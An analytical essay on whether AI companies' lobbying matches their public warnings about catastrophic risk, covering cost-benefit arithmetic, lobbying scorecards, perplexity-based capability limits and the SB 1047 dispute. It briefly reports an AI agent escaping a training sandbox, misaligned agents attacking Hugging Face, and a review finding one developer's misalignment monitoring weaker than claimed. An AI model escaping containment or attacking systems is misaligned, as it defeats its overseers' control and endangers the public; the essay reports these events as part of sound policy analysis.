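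These statements are conditional, and the companies themselves mostly judge whether the conditions are met. Nobody outside Anthropic can show that Anthropic has stopped believing in safe AI. Lehane's commitment has a similar weakness, because OpenAI would decide when a safety risk was "unacceptable" and required it to slow or stop. A critic can still point to past conduct. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and that the pause really hurt its competitive position. Such a pause is better evidence of sincerity than a promise about the future.

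The statements are more useful for judging what these companies tell legislators. A company that wants governments to decide when development should slow cannot easily argue that legislators should not set the pace, though it can still argue that a particular bill sets it badly. The critic must then address that argument.

### Why a shared belief can lead to different votes

The inequality in the first section compared the danger with and without a policy. It can also be written using *d*, the share of the risk that a bill removes. If the risk falls from *p* to *q*, then *d* = (*p* − *q*) / *p*, and the bill is worth supporting when

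*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose two developers both think there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 trillion. Both also think a bill would cost society $10 billion. The first developer expects the bill to remove 2 percent of the risk, which is worth $20 billion, so it should support the bill. The second expects it to remove half a percent, worth $5 billion, so it should oppose it. The two companies could therefore issue identical warnings about risk and lobby on opposite sides of the bill without either contradicting itself.

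Beliefs about *d* can also change while warnings stay the same. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now expects that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Someone whose *p* never changed could therefore oppose a pause in 2023 and support slower development in 2026.

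Amodei's own estimate of the danger has also grown. He thinks AI's contribution to building the next generation of AI has sharply accelerated progress since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. His change of position therefore isn't an example of *d* changing alone, and few real cases will involve a change in *d* alone.

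### Why large warnings make opposition harder to justify

A critic can use the same arithmetic against the company. To be worth its cost, the bill has to remove at least a share *c* / (*p* × *L*) of the risk, and that share shrinks as *p* and *L* grow. The table keeps the cost at $10 billion.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Smallest share of risk the bill must remove |
|---|---|---|
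| 1% | $1 trillion | 100% |
| 1% | $10 trillion | 10% |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| 10% | $100 trillion | 0.1% |

Some people at these companies hold beliefs that belong in the last row or beyond it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. One hundred trillion dollars is roughly a year of the world's economic output, which is surely too low a figure for human extinction. Even at that figure, someone who shared Hubinger's view could oppose a $10 billion bill on cost only if it would remove less than a thousandth of the risk, and nobody can estimate *d* that precisely. If the second developer in the example raised *L* to $100 trillion, it would have to change sides, because its half a percent would then be worth $50 billion.

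A company that warns of severe risks from AI can't reasonably oppose a low-cost safety bill just because the benefit looks small. It has to give a reason to think the bill would do nothing or make matters worse.

It may have such a reason if the bill would increase the danger. In that case *d* is negative, and a larger *p* or *L* strengthens the case against the bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause AI development because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A developer that agreed could oppose a national pause because it feared a catastrophe. This argument is much weaker against a law that requires developers to publish safety plans they have already written, since publication slows them very little.

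The more a company expects AI to achieve, the more harm it may also expect from a pause. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many preventable deaths, a far greater harm than losing $10 billion. Transparency rules and incident reports would cause much less of this harm, if any. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they accuse a worried company of fighting a disclosure law than when they accuse it of refusing to support a pause.

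Another problem with the critic's arithmetic is that it would justify almost any bill. With a large enough *L*, every bill that removes even a little risk passes the test, including bills that conflict with one another. Legislators have limited time, and a weak law may use up the political will for a better one. A company can fairly say that it opposes one bill because it wants another, but to be credible it should name the better bill and work for it. Lehane writes that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessment, but supports a California bill on the subject because Congress has not acted. That is a reasonable way to handle the conflict, and an outsider can check it.

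Amodei explains more fully why Anthropic supported modest laws despite its fears. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected severe dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. Legislation written too early could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the main risks. The company therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, because the disclosures they required could later help legislators write more precise rules. In terms of the inequality, he thought *d* was low for strict laws because nobody knew enough to write them well.

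A critic may doubt that account, because Amodei wrote it after the fact and it suited a company that wanted to keep releasing models. Letters that companies sent while a bill was pending are better evidence of their reasons. But Amodei now writes that the risks are "clearly here" and that it is time for binding regulation. His account therefore commits Anthropic to not opposing a testing law on the grounds that nobody knows what to test for, at least where the law covers the four dangers he lists.

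Lehane likewise says OpenAI now supports some bills it had not endorsed before, having reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities. If new capabilities changed the company's view of the danger, that is a good reason to change position. The explanation would be more persuasive if OpenAI had said in advance which capabilities would change its mind.

### The penalty on candour

Used alone, the own-words test favors companies that say nothing about risk. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that DeepSeek and its leadership did not discuss extreme risks from AI, so critics can't accuse DeepSeek of lobbying against its stated fears, whatever it lobbies for. Mensch can also oppose every law on catastrophic risk without contradicting himself. Anthropic's leaders regularly describe the dangers, so the company can contradict itself each time a bill comes up. If scorers published only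 the contradictions, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to stop publishing its concerns about risk.

Marketing, which some people suspect is the motive for the warnings, can't explain much of the pattern. In 2023 and 2024 the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had plenty of AI to sell, yet they mostly dismissed or played down the possibility of extinction. Even when a warning helps the company that gives it, for instance by making its product sound powerful, the public may still be better off knowing about the risk.

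*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies in which participants judged people who condemned bad behaviour. Condemning an act made a person seem moral, and did so more convincingly than directly claiming to behave well. Participants judged people who turned out to do what they had condemned more harshly than people who had lied about their own conduct. They did not judge people negatively for condemning an act while admitting that they did it themselves, but admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. Jordan and colleagues concluded that people resent the false impression of good conduct that condemnation creates more than the inconsistency between values and actions.

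The participants were judging individuals, so the results may not fully apply to companies, but they suggest that a fair accusation should concern whether a company has given a false impression. Someone who hears a developer warn of catastrophe will probably assume that it supports strong laws to prevent one. If the developer is quietly working to weaken those laws, its warning has misled that person. A developer that publishes its objections alongside its warnings has removed most of the false impression, even if the objections are bad.

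Climate campaigners have found that some companies respond to criticism by going quiet, which is known as greenhushing. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum required. South Pole sells climate services, so it has an interest in companies talking about their targets. Its survey shows that some companies with good targets don't advertise them, but it can't prove that fear of criticism is the reason. Silence helps a company less under InfluenceMap's method, which still scores the company for opposing a carbon price.

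Scorers can reduce the penalty by assessing candour separately, as the Future of Life Institute does to some extent when it records what leaders say about extreme risks. They could then report that one company discloses a great deal and has contradicted itself twice, while another has disclosed nothing, which leaves no basis for a comparison. Scorers should not count that lack of evidence as a pass. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires help a little, because large developers can't stay silent.

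### When executives, staff and lobbyists disagree

Executives at the same company can describe risk differently. Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks, but in February 2025 Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out." Because Pichai leads the company, his words are better evidence of the position Google's lobbyists represent. A critic who wants to use Hassabis's statements should say that Google's lobbying conflicts with the warnings of its leading AI executive, since that claim doesn't depend on what Pichai believes.

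EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives Altman and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and safeguards. Their joint post eleven days later is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's position than a remark by either man.

Staff are often more worried than the official statements suggest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither his employer nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. In late November Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Employees don't usually speak for their employer, so these accounts don't establish a company's stated belief, but they are relevant to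 whether its official statements are complete. If a company tells a legislature that its risks are under control while many of its own researchers think otherwise, legislators should ask to hear from the researchers.

The disagreement at OpenAI extends to what the company has lobbied for. On September 9 Axios quoted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as saying that technology companies had long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. As an example, he said OpenAI had tried to weaken or block bills that would require outside audits, in Massachusetts and elsewhere. On the same day Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both statements could be true if the company had opposed a strict audit clause and supported a milder one, or had changed its position during the year. The dated amendments and letters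 would settle the question, which the two statements leave open.

Political donations can also conflict with a company's statements. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes reactions to an earlier OpenAI policy paper. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the paper a real improvement and praised its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. People consider Lehane a force behind the committee, and Brockman is a leading donor. Brockman is free to donate his own money as he likes, and a donation to a committee is weaker evidence than a letter about a bill. But when the people who sign a company's proposals also fund campaigns against similar ones, a critic can reasonably ask them to explain both.

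### Checking a company's estimate of its own risk

The own-words test takes the company's risk estimate as given. That is reasonable for catching contradictions, but it lets a company lower its own standard by announcing that its risk is small, which outsiders have trouble checking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's reviewers received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, neither of which a journalist or a legislator's assistant would normally have.

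METR went further in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples withheld from the public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

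When a company lobbies, the reason for a low risk estimate matters as much as the estimate itself. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, a law requiring similar safeguards would add little at that company, and the company could honestly say so. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve, and the case for the law will get stronger every few months. A critic who quotes only "the risk is low", or a legislator who hears only that in testimony, would miss this difference.

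METR's findings also show that a risk statement can serve as part of a benchmark only if someone outside the company has seen the withheld evidence and is free to disagree in public. Anthropic allowed that in this case, which deserves some credit. A company that published the same reassuring estimate without outside review should get less trust.

### OpenAI and Anthropic try to write a shared limit

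In late 2026, two companies began to discuss the kind of limit that AI policy lacks. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

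Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *P*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Developers usually measure this after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

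On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed preserving human control by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

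Pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers later use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems and behaving well, and perplexity measured before that stage doesn't reflect the improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed GPT-5.2, even though it could do far more.

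Comparing companies is also difficult, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 600. A developer whose method divides the passage into 300 tokens would report an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7, while one whose method divides it into 200 would report an average loss of 3 and a perplexity of about 20. Averaging over characters instead can correct for this, but the models would still have learned from different text. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful anyway, especially for tracking one company's progress over time, and has called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain its objections.

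On December 4, Anthropic published its loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where the limit does not apply. He nevertheless shares Pachocki's basic aim. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone.

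This is closer to the Paris temperature goal than anything else companies have offered, since it would attach a number to a shared commitment. But the number would measure capability rather than danger. The companies would also set the goal, supply the evidence and judge when they had met the conditions. Under InfluenceMap's standard, different parties do those jobs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related objection to Amodei's September plan, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

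Both companies have good technical reasons for their preferred measures, and they may also have commercial ones. Outsiders could trust a limit more if embedded evaluators checked the figures and a government decided what a company had to show before crossing it. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes evaluators, rules for pacing frontier development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. A legislator could write those provisions into a bill now. If Anthropic then opposed them, critics could quote its chief executive's proposal. They could also ask OpenAI to reconcile any opposition with its claim that every frontier lab should be willing to put human control first.

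## How existing scorecards grade AI lobbying

The best-known scorecard for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence the institute's staff had collected up to June 3. For the policy engagement indicator, the staff listed each company's positions on named laws and bills. The reviewers read that list together with nine other indicators and gave one grade for the whole domain, Information Sharing and Public Messaging.

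### One grade for ten indicators

Most of the other nine indicators have little to do with legislation. They cover whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how the model should behave, whether it has joined voluntary schemes, how it reports serious incidents, and how openly its leaders discuss extreme risks. The institute doesn't weight the indicators, so each reviewer decides how much lobbying counts toward the grade.

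The grading scale also combines disclosure, cooperation with outside evaluators and advocacy in each letter. The part about advocacy runs as follows.

| Grade | What the scale expects on policy |
|---|---|
| A | Advocates, in public and to legislators, for "stronger safety and accountability standards" |
| B | Publicly supports most safety initiatives, with some self-interest |
| C | Takes mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation |
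| D | Plays down risks or discourages stronger oversight |
| F | Actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public about risk |

The grading scale rewards lobbying for stronger standards but doesn't specify how much stronger they must be. In a state with no AI law, a company could earn an A by lobbying for either published safety plans or licensing, since both would strengthen standards. It is also unclear what grade to give a company that backed SB 53 and then fought the yearly audit in SB 315. Whether a company earns a B depends largely on which "safety initiatives" the institute chose to list. The institute showed reviewers the relevant parts of the EU Code and the three state laws, which could have served as a legal minimum, but it offered them only as context and encouraged reviewers to use their own judgement.

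Lobbying may count for little in a company's overall grade. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, raising a company's lobbying grade from F to A would add 0.4 to its domain score, roughly the step from B to B+. The overall grade would rise by less than 0.07 because it averages six domains. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 overall, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. Any of the top four companies could therefore go from the worst possible record on legislation to the best without changing rank. Reviewers may have given lobbying more weight than this, but outsiders can't tell because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

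### What the reviewers concluded

The published summary combines the reviewers' comments. One comment concerns Leading the Future, the industry-friendly committee mentioned in the previous section. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

| Company | Domain grade | Reviewers' comments on policy and public messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Generally positive engagement |
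| OpenAI | B− | Shifting posture: opposed SB 53, backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month, connected to Leading the Future |
| Google DeepMind | B− | "Largely uncooperative on policy", in contrast to what Demis Hassabis says in public |
| Meta | D+ | Adversarial towards safety regulation, though its attitude to risk has shifted under new leadership |
| xAI | D | Largely silent, apart from Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047 |
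| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D | None on lobbying |
| DeepSeek | D− | None on lobbying |
| Mistral | D− | The most dismissive of frontier AI risk |

Google DeepMind's grade shows why this column is not a ranking of lobbying. On the scale, a B means a company supports most safety initiatives, which is hard to reconcile with "largely uncooperative". Google signed the EU Code and the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey, and those indicators probably raised the grade.

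The index also concludes that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI offer reassuring messages about safety that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or legislative stance. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

For xAI, the legislative half of this charge is weak. The institute found no public stance from the company on SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or federal preemption. The only position it lists on an American bill is Musk's support for SB 1047, the most demanding of these bills. Musk's messages aren't especially reassuring either, since he told jurors in his case against Sam Altman that AI "could kill us all". Reviewers had better evidence about xAI's conduct as a developer, including the lack of any sign of a meaningful safety team, than about its lobbying.

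The case against Google is stronger because the company itself opposed SB 1047. But for the three later state laws, the institute lists only opposition from trade groups.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

The reviewers faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but their evidence sheet listed its position as "No public stance". The same words appear in the sheet for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The best public evidence of OpenAI's position is a letter sent on August 11, 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill.

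In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged Governor Newsom to "harmonize" California's rules with others. He recommended that California treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to evaluations with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane did not name SB 53 or write that OpenAI opposed anything.

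OpenAI sometimes states its position on a bill in the subject line. The subject line of its *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) ends with "OPPOSE", and that of its *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter about children's use of companion chatbots, ends with "SUPPORT". The August 2025 letter has no such label, so the evidence sheet is correct if "stance" means a declared position on the bill.

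But the recommendation would have changed the bill a great deal. A developer could have met its duties under SB 53 by signing a different document, which would have left California little to enforce. If the developer signed the EU Code, its obligations might have been about as demanding as before, since the Code is stricter than SB 53 on risk thresholds and outside evaluation. Lehane's "or" would also have let it choose a federal agreement, and he didn't specify what such an agreement had to contain.

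On InfluenceMap's five-point scale, this looks like a −1, the score for seeking major changes that would weaken a proposal. An analyst could dispute that score because Lehane never declared support for the bill. The label "Opposed SB 53" is somewhat too strong, and "No public stance" leaves out the most important thing OpenAI did.

The institute cited the letter under the heading of federal preemption, although Lehane was asking California to defer voluntarily. It also attributed the phrase "a patchwork of state rules" to the letter, but the phrase comes from OpenAI's (2025) post announcing the letter. Anthropic also complained of a patchwork of state regulations in its statement endorsing SB 53, so the word is poor evidence of opposition.

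The comment about Illinois has a similar problem. The institute's policy engagement entry on Illinois records only that OpenAI endorsed SB 315. It doesn't mention an earlier position from which OpenAI could have backtracked. Reviewers were free to use their own knowledge, and they may well have been right. But a reader who doubts the criticism can't trace it to a document, whereas a reader of an InfluenceMap profile could.

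### A grader that also campaigns

The institute campaigns on AI policy and released the Superintelligence Statement, the call for a conditional ban discussed earlier. Endorsing that statement is one of the ten indicators in the domain that includes lobbying. In defining the indicator, the institute describes an open letter backed by a broad coalition and doesn't mention its own role. Five pages later, in an entry about Z.ai, it calls the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement". Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, so two of the ten measure how a company responded to the institute's own requests.

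This is a conflict of interest, though the results suggest it had little effect on the grades. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, while Alibaba did neither, yet both companies received a D. The institute found that four to six current employees at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from their corporate leadership had.

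The choice of reviewers is open to a similar objection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin criticised Leading the Future. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether she should grade its connection to that committee. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, though that objection is more about safety controls than lobbying.

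As a precaution, the institute has outside reviewers give the grades, and it says it chose them for their expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence with links, which lets anyone discover the problem with OpenAI's entry. The scale is absolute, so one company's good grade doesn't lower another's.

As another precaution, the institute has a separate indicator for acknowledging extreme risks, but this reduces the penalty on candour less than it could. The institute uses it to record that Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent, and that Mistral's Arthur Mensch called such warnings "distraction tactics". But the reviewers combine any credit for candour with lobbying in one letter grade, so a frank company that fights safety laws may get the same grade as a quiet one that supports them.

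### AI Lab Watch's record of the same companies

Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch, which the Future of Life Institute lists as last updated in September 2025, also recorded what AI companies had lobbied for. He linked to letters and registered positions and added his own opinions, but did not grade the lobbying. His record conflicts with the institute's on several points.

| Company and bill | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
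|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 | No public stance | Opposed |
| Meta, SB 53 | No public stance | Called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it |
| Anthropic, RAISE Act | N/A | Its policy chief, Jack Clark, was critical |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Early concerns, then cautious support | "Support if amended", then neutral on the final version |
| Meta, SB 1047 | Lobbied against it | Opposed it, under a registered position of "Concerns" |

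Some of the differences come from incomplete searching. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), an earlier version of the sheet, marked some gaps "No publicly available information found", which reports the result of a search. "No public stance" is a claim about the company, and in Meta's case it seems to be wrong.

Observers interpret Anthropic's position on SB 1047 differently. The company told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain and still had concerns. The institute treats this as cautious support. Stein-Perlman thought many people overestimated Anthropic's support, because someone who considers a bill barely better than nothing might sensibly prefer to wait for a better one.

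Stein-Perlman also doubted that the newer bills were much of a test. SB 53 and the RAISE Act seemed to him too weak to make a significant difference to safety, but experts he trusted were more optimistic, so on balance he judged that both would do substantial good. He wrote that strong regulation was not under consideration, and that every American frontier developer opposed it to some degree.

If Stein-Perlman's first impression was right, a scorecard built on these bills has the same weakness as the legal floor, and mostly separates companies that accept a small burden from those that don't. He also suspected that companies were more hostile to regulation in private than in public, which a list of public positions can't show.

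### ControlAI's pairs of statements and actions

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* applies a version of the own-words test. ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, lists statements by companies and their leaders under "What They Say" and contrasting conduct under "What They Do". ControlAI's *Projects* dates the collection to January 2025. The collection has no grades or scale, so readers have to judge each pair for themselves.

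The strongest pair concerning Anthropic contrasts its view that governments should create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying on the testing and auditing proposed in California. Both concern the same subject, so a critic needs few extra assumptions. Anthropic could still answer that it wanted a different kind of testing, and that it wrote to the governor more favourably about SB 1047 after legislators amended it. The pair omits that letter, though Anthropic sent it months before the collection appeared.

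Two other pairs contrast warnings about large-scale destruction and extinction with the company's positions on enforcement. In one, Anthropic wanted companies to face fines only after a catastrophe. These pairs depend on a premise that the say-do accusation leaves out, that anyone with those fears should want penalties before any harm occurs. Many readers will find that plausible, since a fine is of little use after an extinction. But a state bill can cover much smaller catastrophes, and the threat of a fine might deter a company from risking one.

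Some of the pairs don't concern lobbying. One contrasts a promise not to advance the state of the art with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another compares Altman's early remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with a later statement that his worst fear was the effect on industry. That pair documents a change in what OpenAI's leader tells the public, which may or may not reflect a change of mind.

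The three sources therefore describe Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 as cautious support, neutrality or opposition. ControlAI records the company's lobbying for changes to the bill, and the other two also cover its view of the result. A scorer would have to decide whether to grade the changes a company asked for, its final position, or both.

### What trackers published in 2026 measure

No organisation appears to have published a scorecard in 2026 devoted to AI companies' lobbying, though several have measured the amount of it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that lobbyist activity on AI had grown by 265 percent in three years. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 of the lobbyists, or 30 percent. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. These counts don't distinguish lobbying for compulsory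 audits from lobbying against them.

Other projects describe connections or methods. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of who is connected to whom. The research behind the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* sorts industry influence by mechanism, such as the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Both could help a scorer find evidence, but someone would still have to decide which positions were good.

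*OpenAI Report Card*, from October, does give grades, and it bases them on the terms of an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. One term required OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to add a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The foundation added one about six weeks before the deadline, and the graders concluded that it had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Even though OpenAI had signed specific terms, the graders wanted to hold it to more than they required.

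### Whose position a trade association represents

The institute treats trade associations differently from one entry to the next. It reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) opposition to SB 315 under both Google and Meta, carefully identifying each company as a member. But on the RAISE Act, it writes that Meta opposed the bill "through multiple affiliated groups", naming CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance. For Google, it writes only that industry groups with ties to the company opposed the bill.

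According to AI Lab Watch, CCIA and Tech:NYC represent both Google and Meta, while the third group, the AI Alliance, represents only Meta. The institute therefore counts the same lobbying by CCIA and Tech:NYC as Meta's own opposition in one entry and as something less direct in the other. Meta may have pushed harder inside those two groups, but the institute gives no evidence of that.

Scorecards can also mislead readers by naming only some of an association's members. The institute's entry on TechNet and SB 53 names Google as a company TechNet represents but doesn't list the others, so readers can't tell whether other graded companies also belong. If they do, Google looks worse only because it is the one the entry names. AI Lab Watch handled this better for the RAISE Act by naming each association and the large AI companies it represented.

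InfluenceMap profiles industry associations separately from companies. Each association's lobbying gets its own score, and an analyst can separately assess how close each member is to the association, for instance by checking whether the member sits on its board or has publicly dissented. An AI scorecard could do the same without settling which policies are best. ControlAI's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover trade associations.

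### Company money and executives' money

Political donations are hard to grade, partly because some come from companies and others from their executives. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The institute reports that this group aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. It lists each group under the corresponding company, although Anthropic gave company money and Brockman gave his own. It adds that, according to Lehane, OpenAI doesn't directly fund any super PAC.

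The same record omits some company money. AI Lab Watch noted in 2025 that Meta was reportedly putting tens of millions of dollars into each of two super PACs. The institute's 2026 entry on Meta's policy engagement mentions neither. Someone comparing the entries would see the personal donations of OpenAI's president but no corporate donations from Meta, even though corporate donations are better evidence of a company's position.

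There is still a good argument for counting Leading the Future against OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that both Lehane and Brockman helped found it. Lehane runs OpenAI's relations with governments and signs its letters to them. When the company's chief lobbyist helps start a group that opposes safety testing, legislators will reasonably take it as a sign of what the company wants, whoever funds the group.

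But if every personal gift counted for the donor's employer, OpenAI would be on both sides of the same elections. Hashim and Irwin also report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have given money to the groups opposing Leading the Future, and that a backlash among OpenAI's staff led Brockman to withdraw a $25 million donation. A scorer can justify counting the president's gifts but not the researchers', because the president has authority over what the company does. The scorer should set that rule before anyone looks up the donations.

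A combined spending total doesn't show whether a particular company wants stronger or weaker AI laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, including donors on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. That total suits the group's purpose, because it objects to large donations regardless of what they support.

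Even a well-attributed donation is weak evidence of the donor's position on a bill, because committees support candidates, who have views on many issues. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June. Leading the Future later spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. Public First gave $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047. This spending does not establish that Leading the Future favours a kill switch or that Anthropic now supports SB 1047.

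Outsiders can't identify the donors behind some spending. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that would run advertisements promoting federal over state regulation. Because these advertisements directly concern policy, they would be more useful to a scorer than spending on candidates. But Build American AI is a nonprofit and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Lehane's assurance that OpenAI doesn't directly fund super PACs doesn't cover donations to this group.

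## How a disputed benchmark weakens the accusation

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case of AI companies resisting a safety bill after some of them warned about the dangers it addressed. Most large developers put their positions in writing, legislators rewrote the bill during the debate, and the governor published his reasons for vetoing it. People who have read the same letters still disagree about which companies acted on their stated beliefs.

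### What the companies wrote about SB 1047

As of June 2024, the bill would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release a model that posed such a risk, and from 2028 it would need a certificate from an accredited auditor. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee the system. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. Committee staff at the California State Assembly called these requirements "not onerous" and noted that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

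Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that month. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Sherman said Meta shared the goal of safe development but objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He meant that nobody had agreed on how to test models for these dangers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported Google's warning that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

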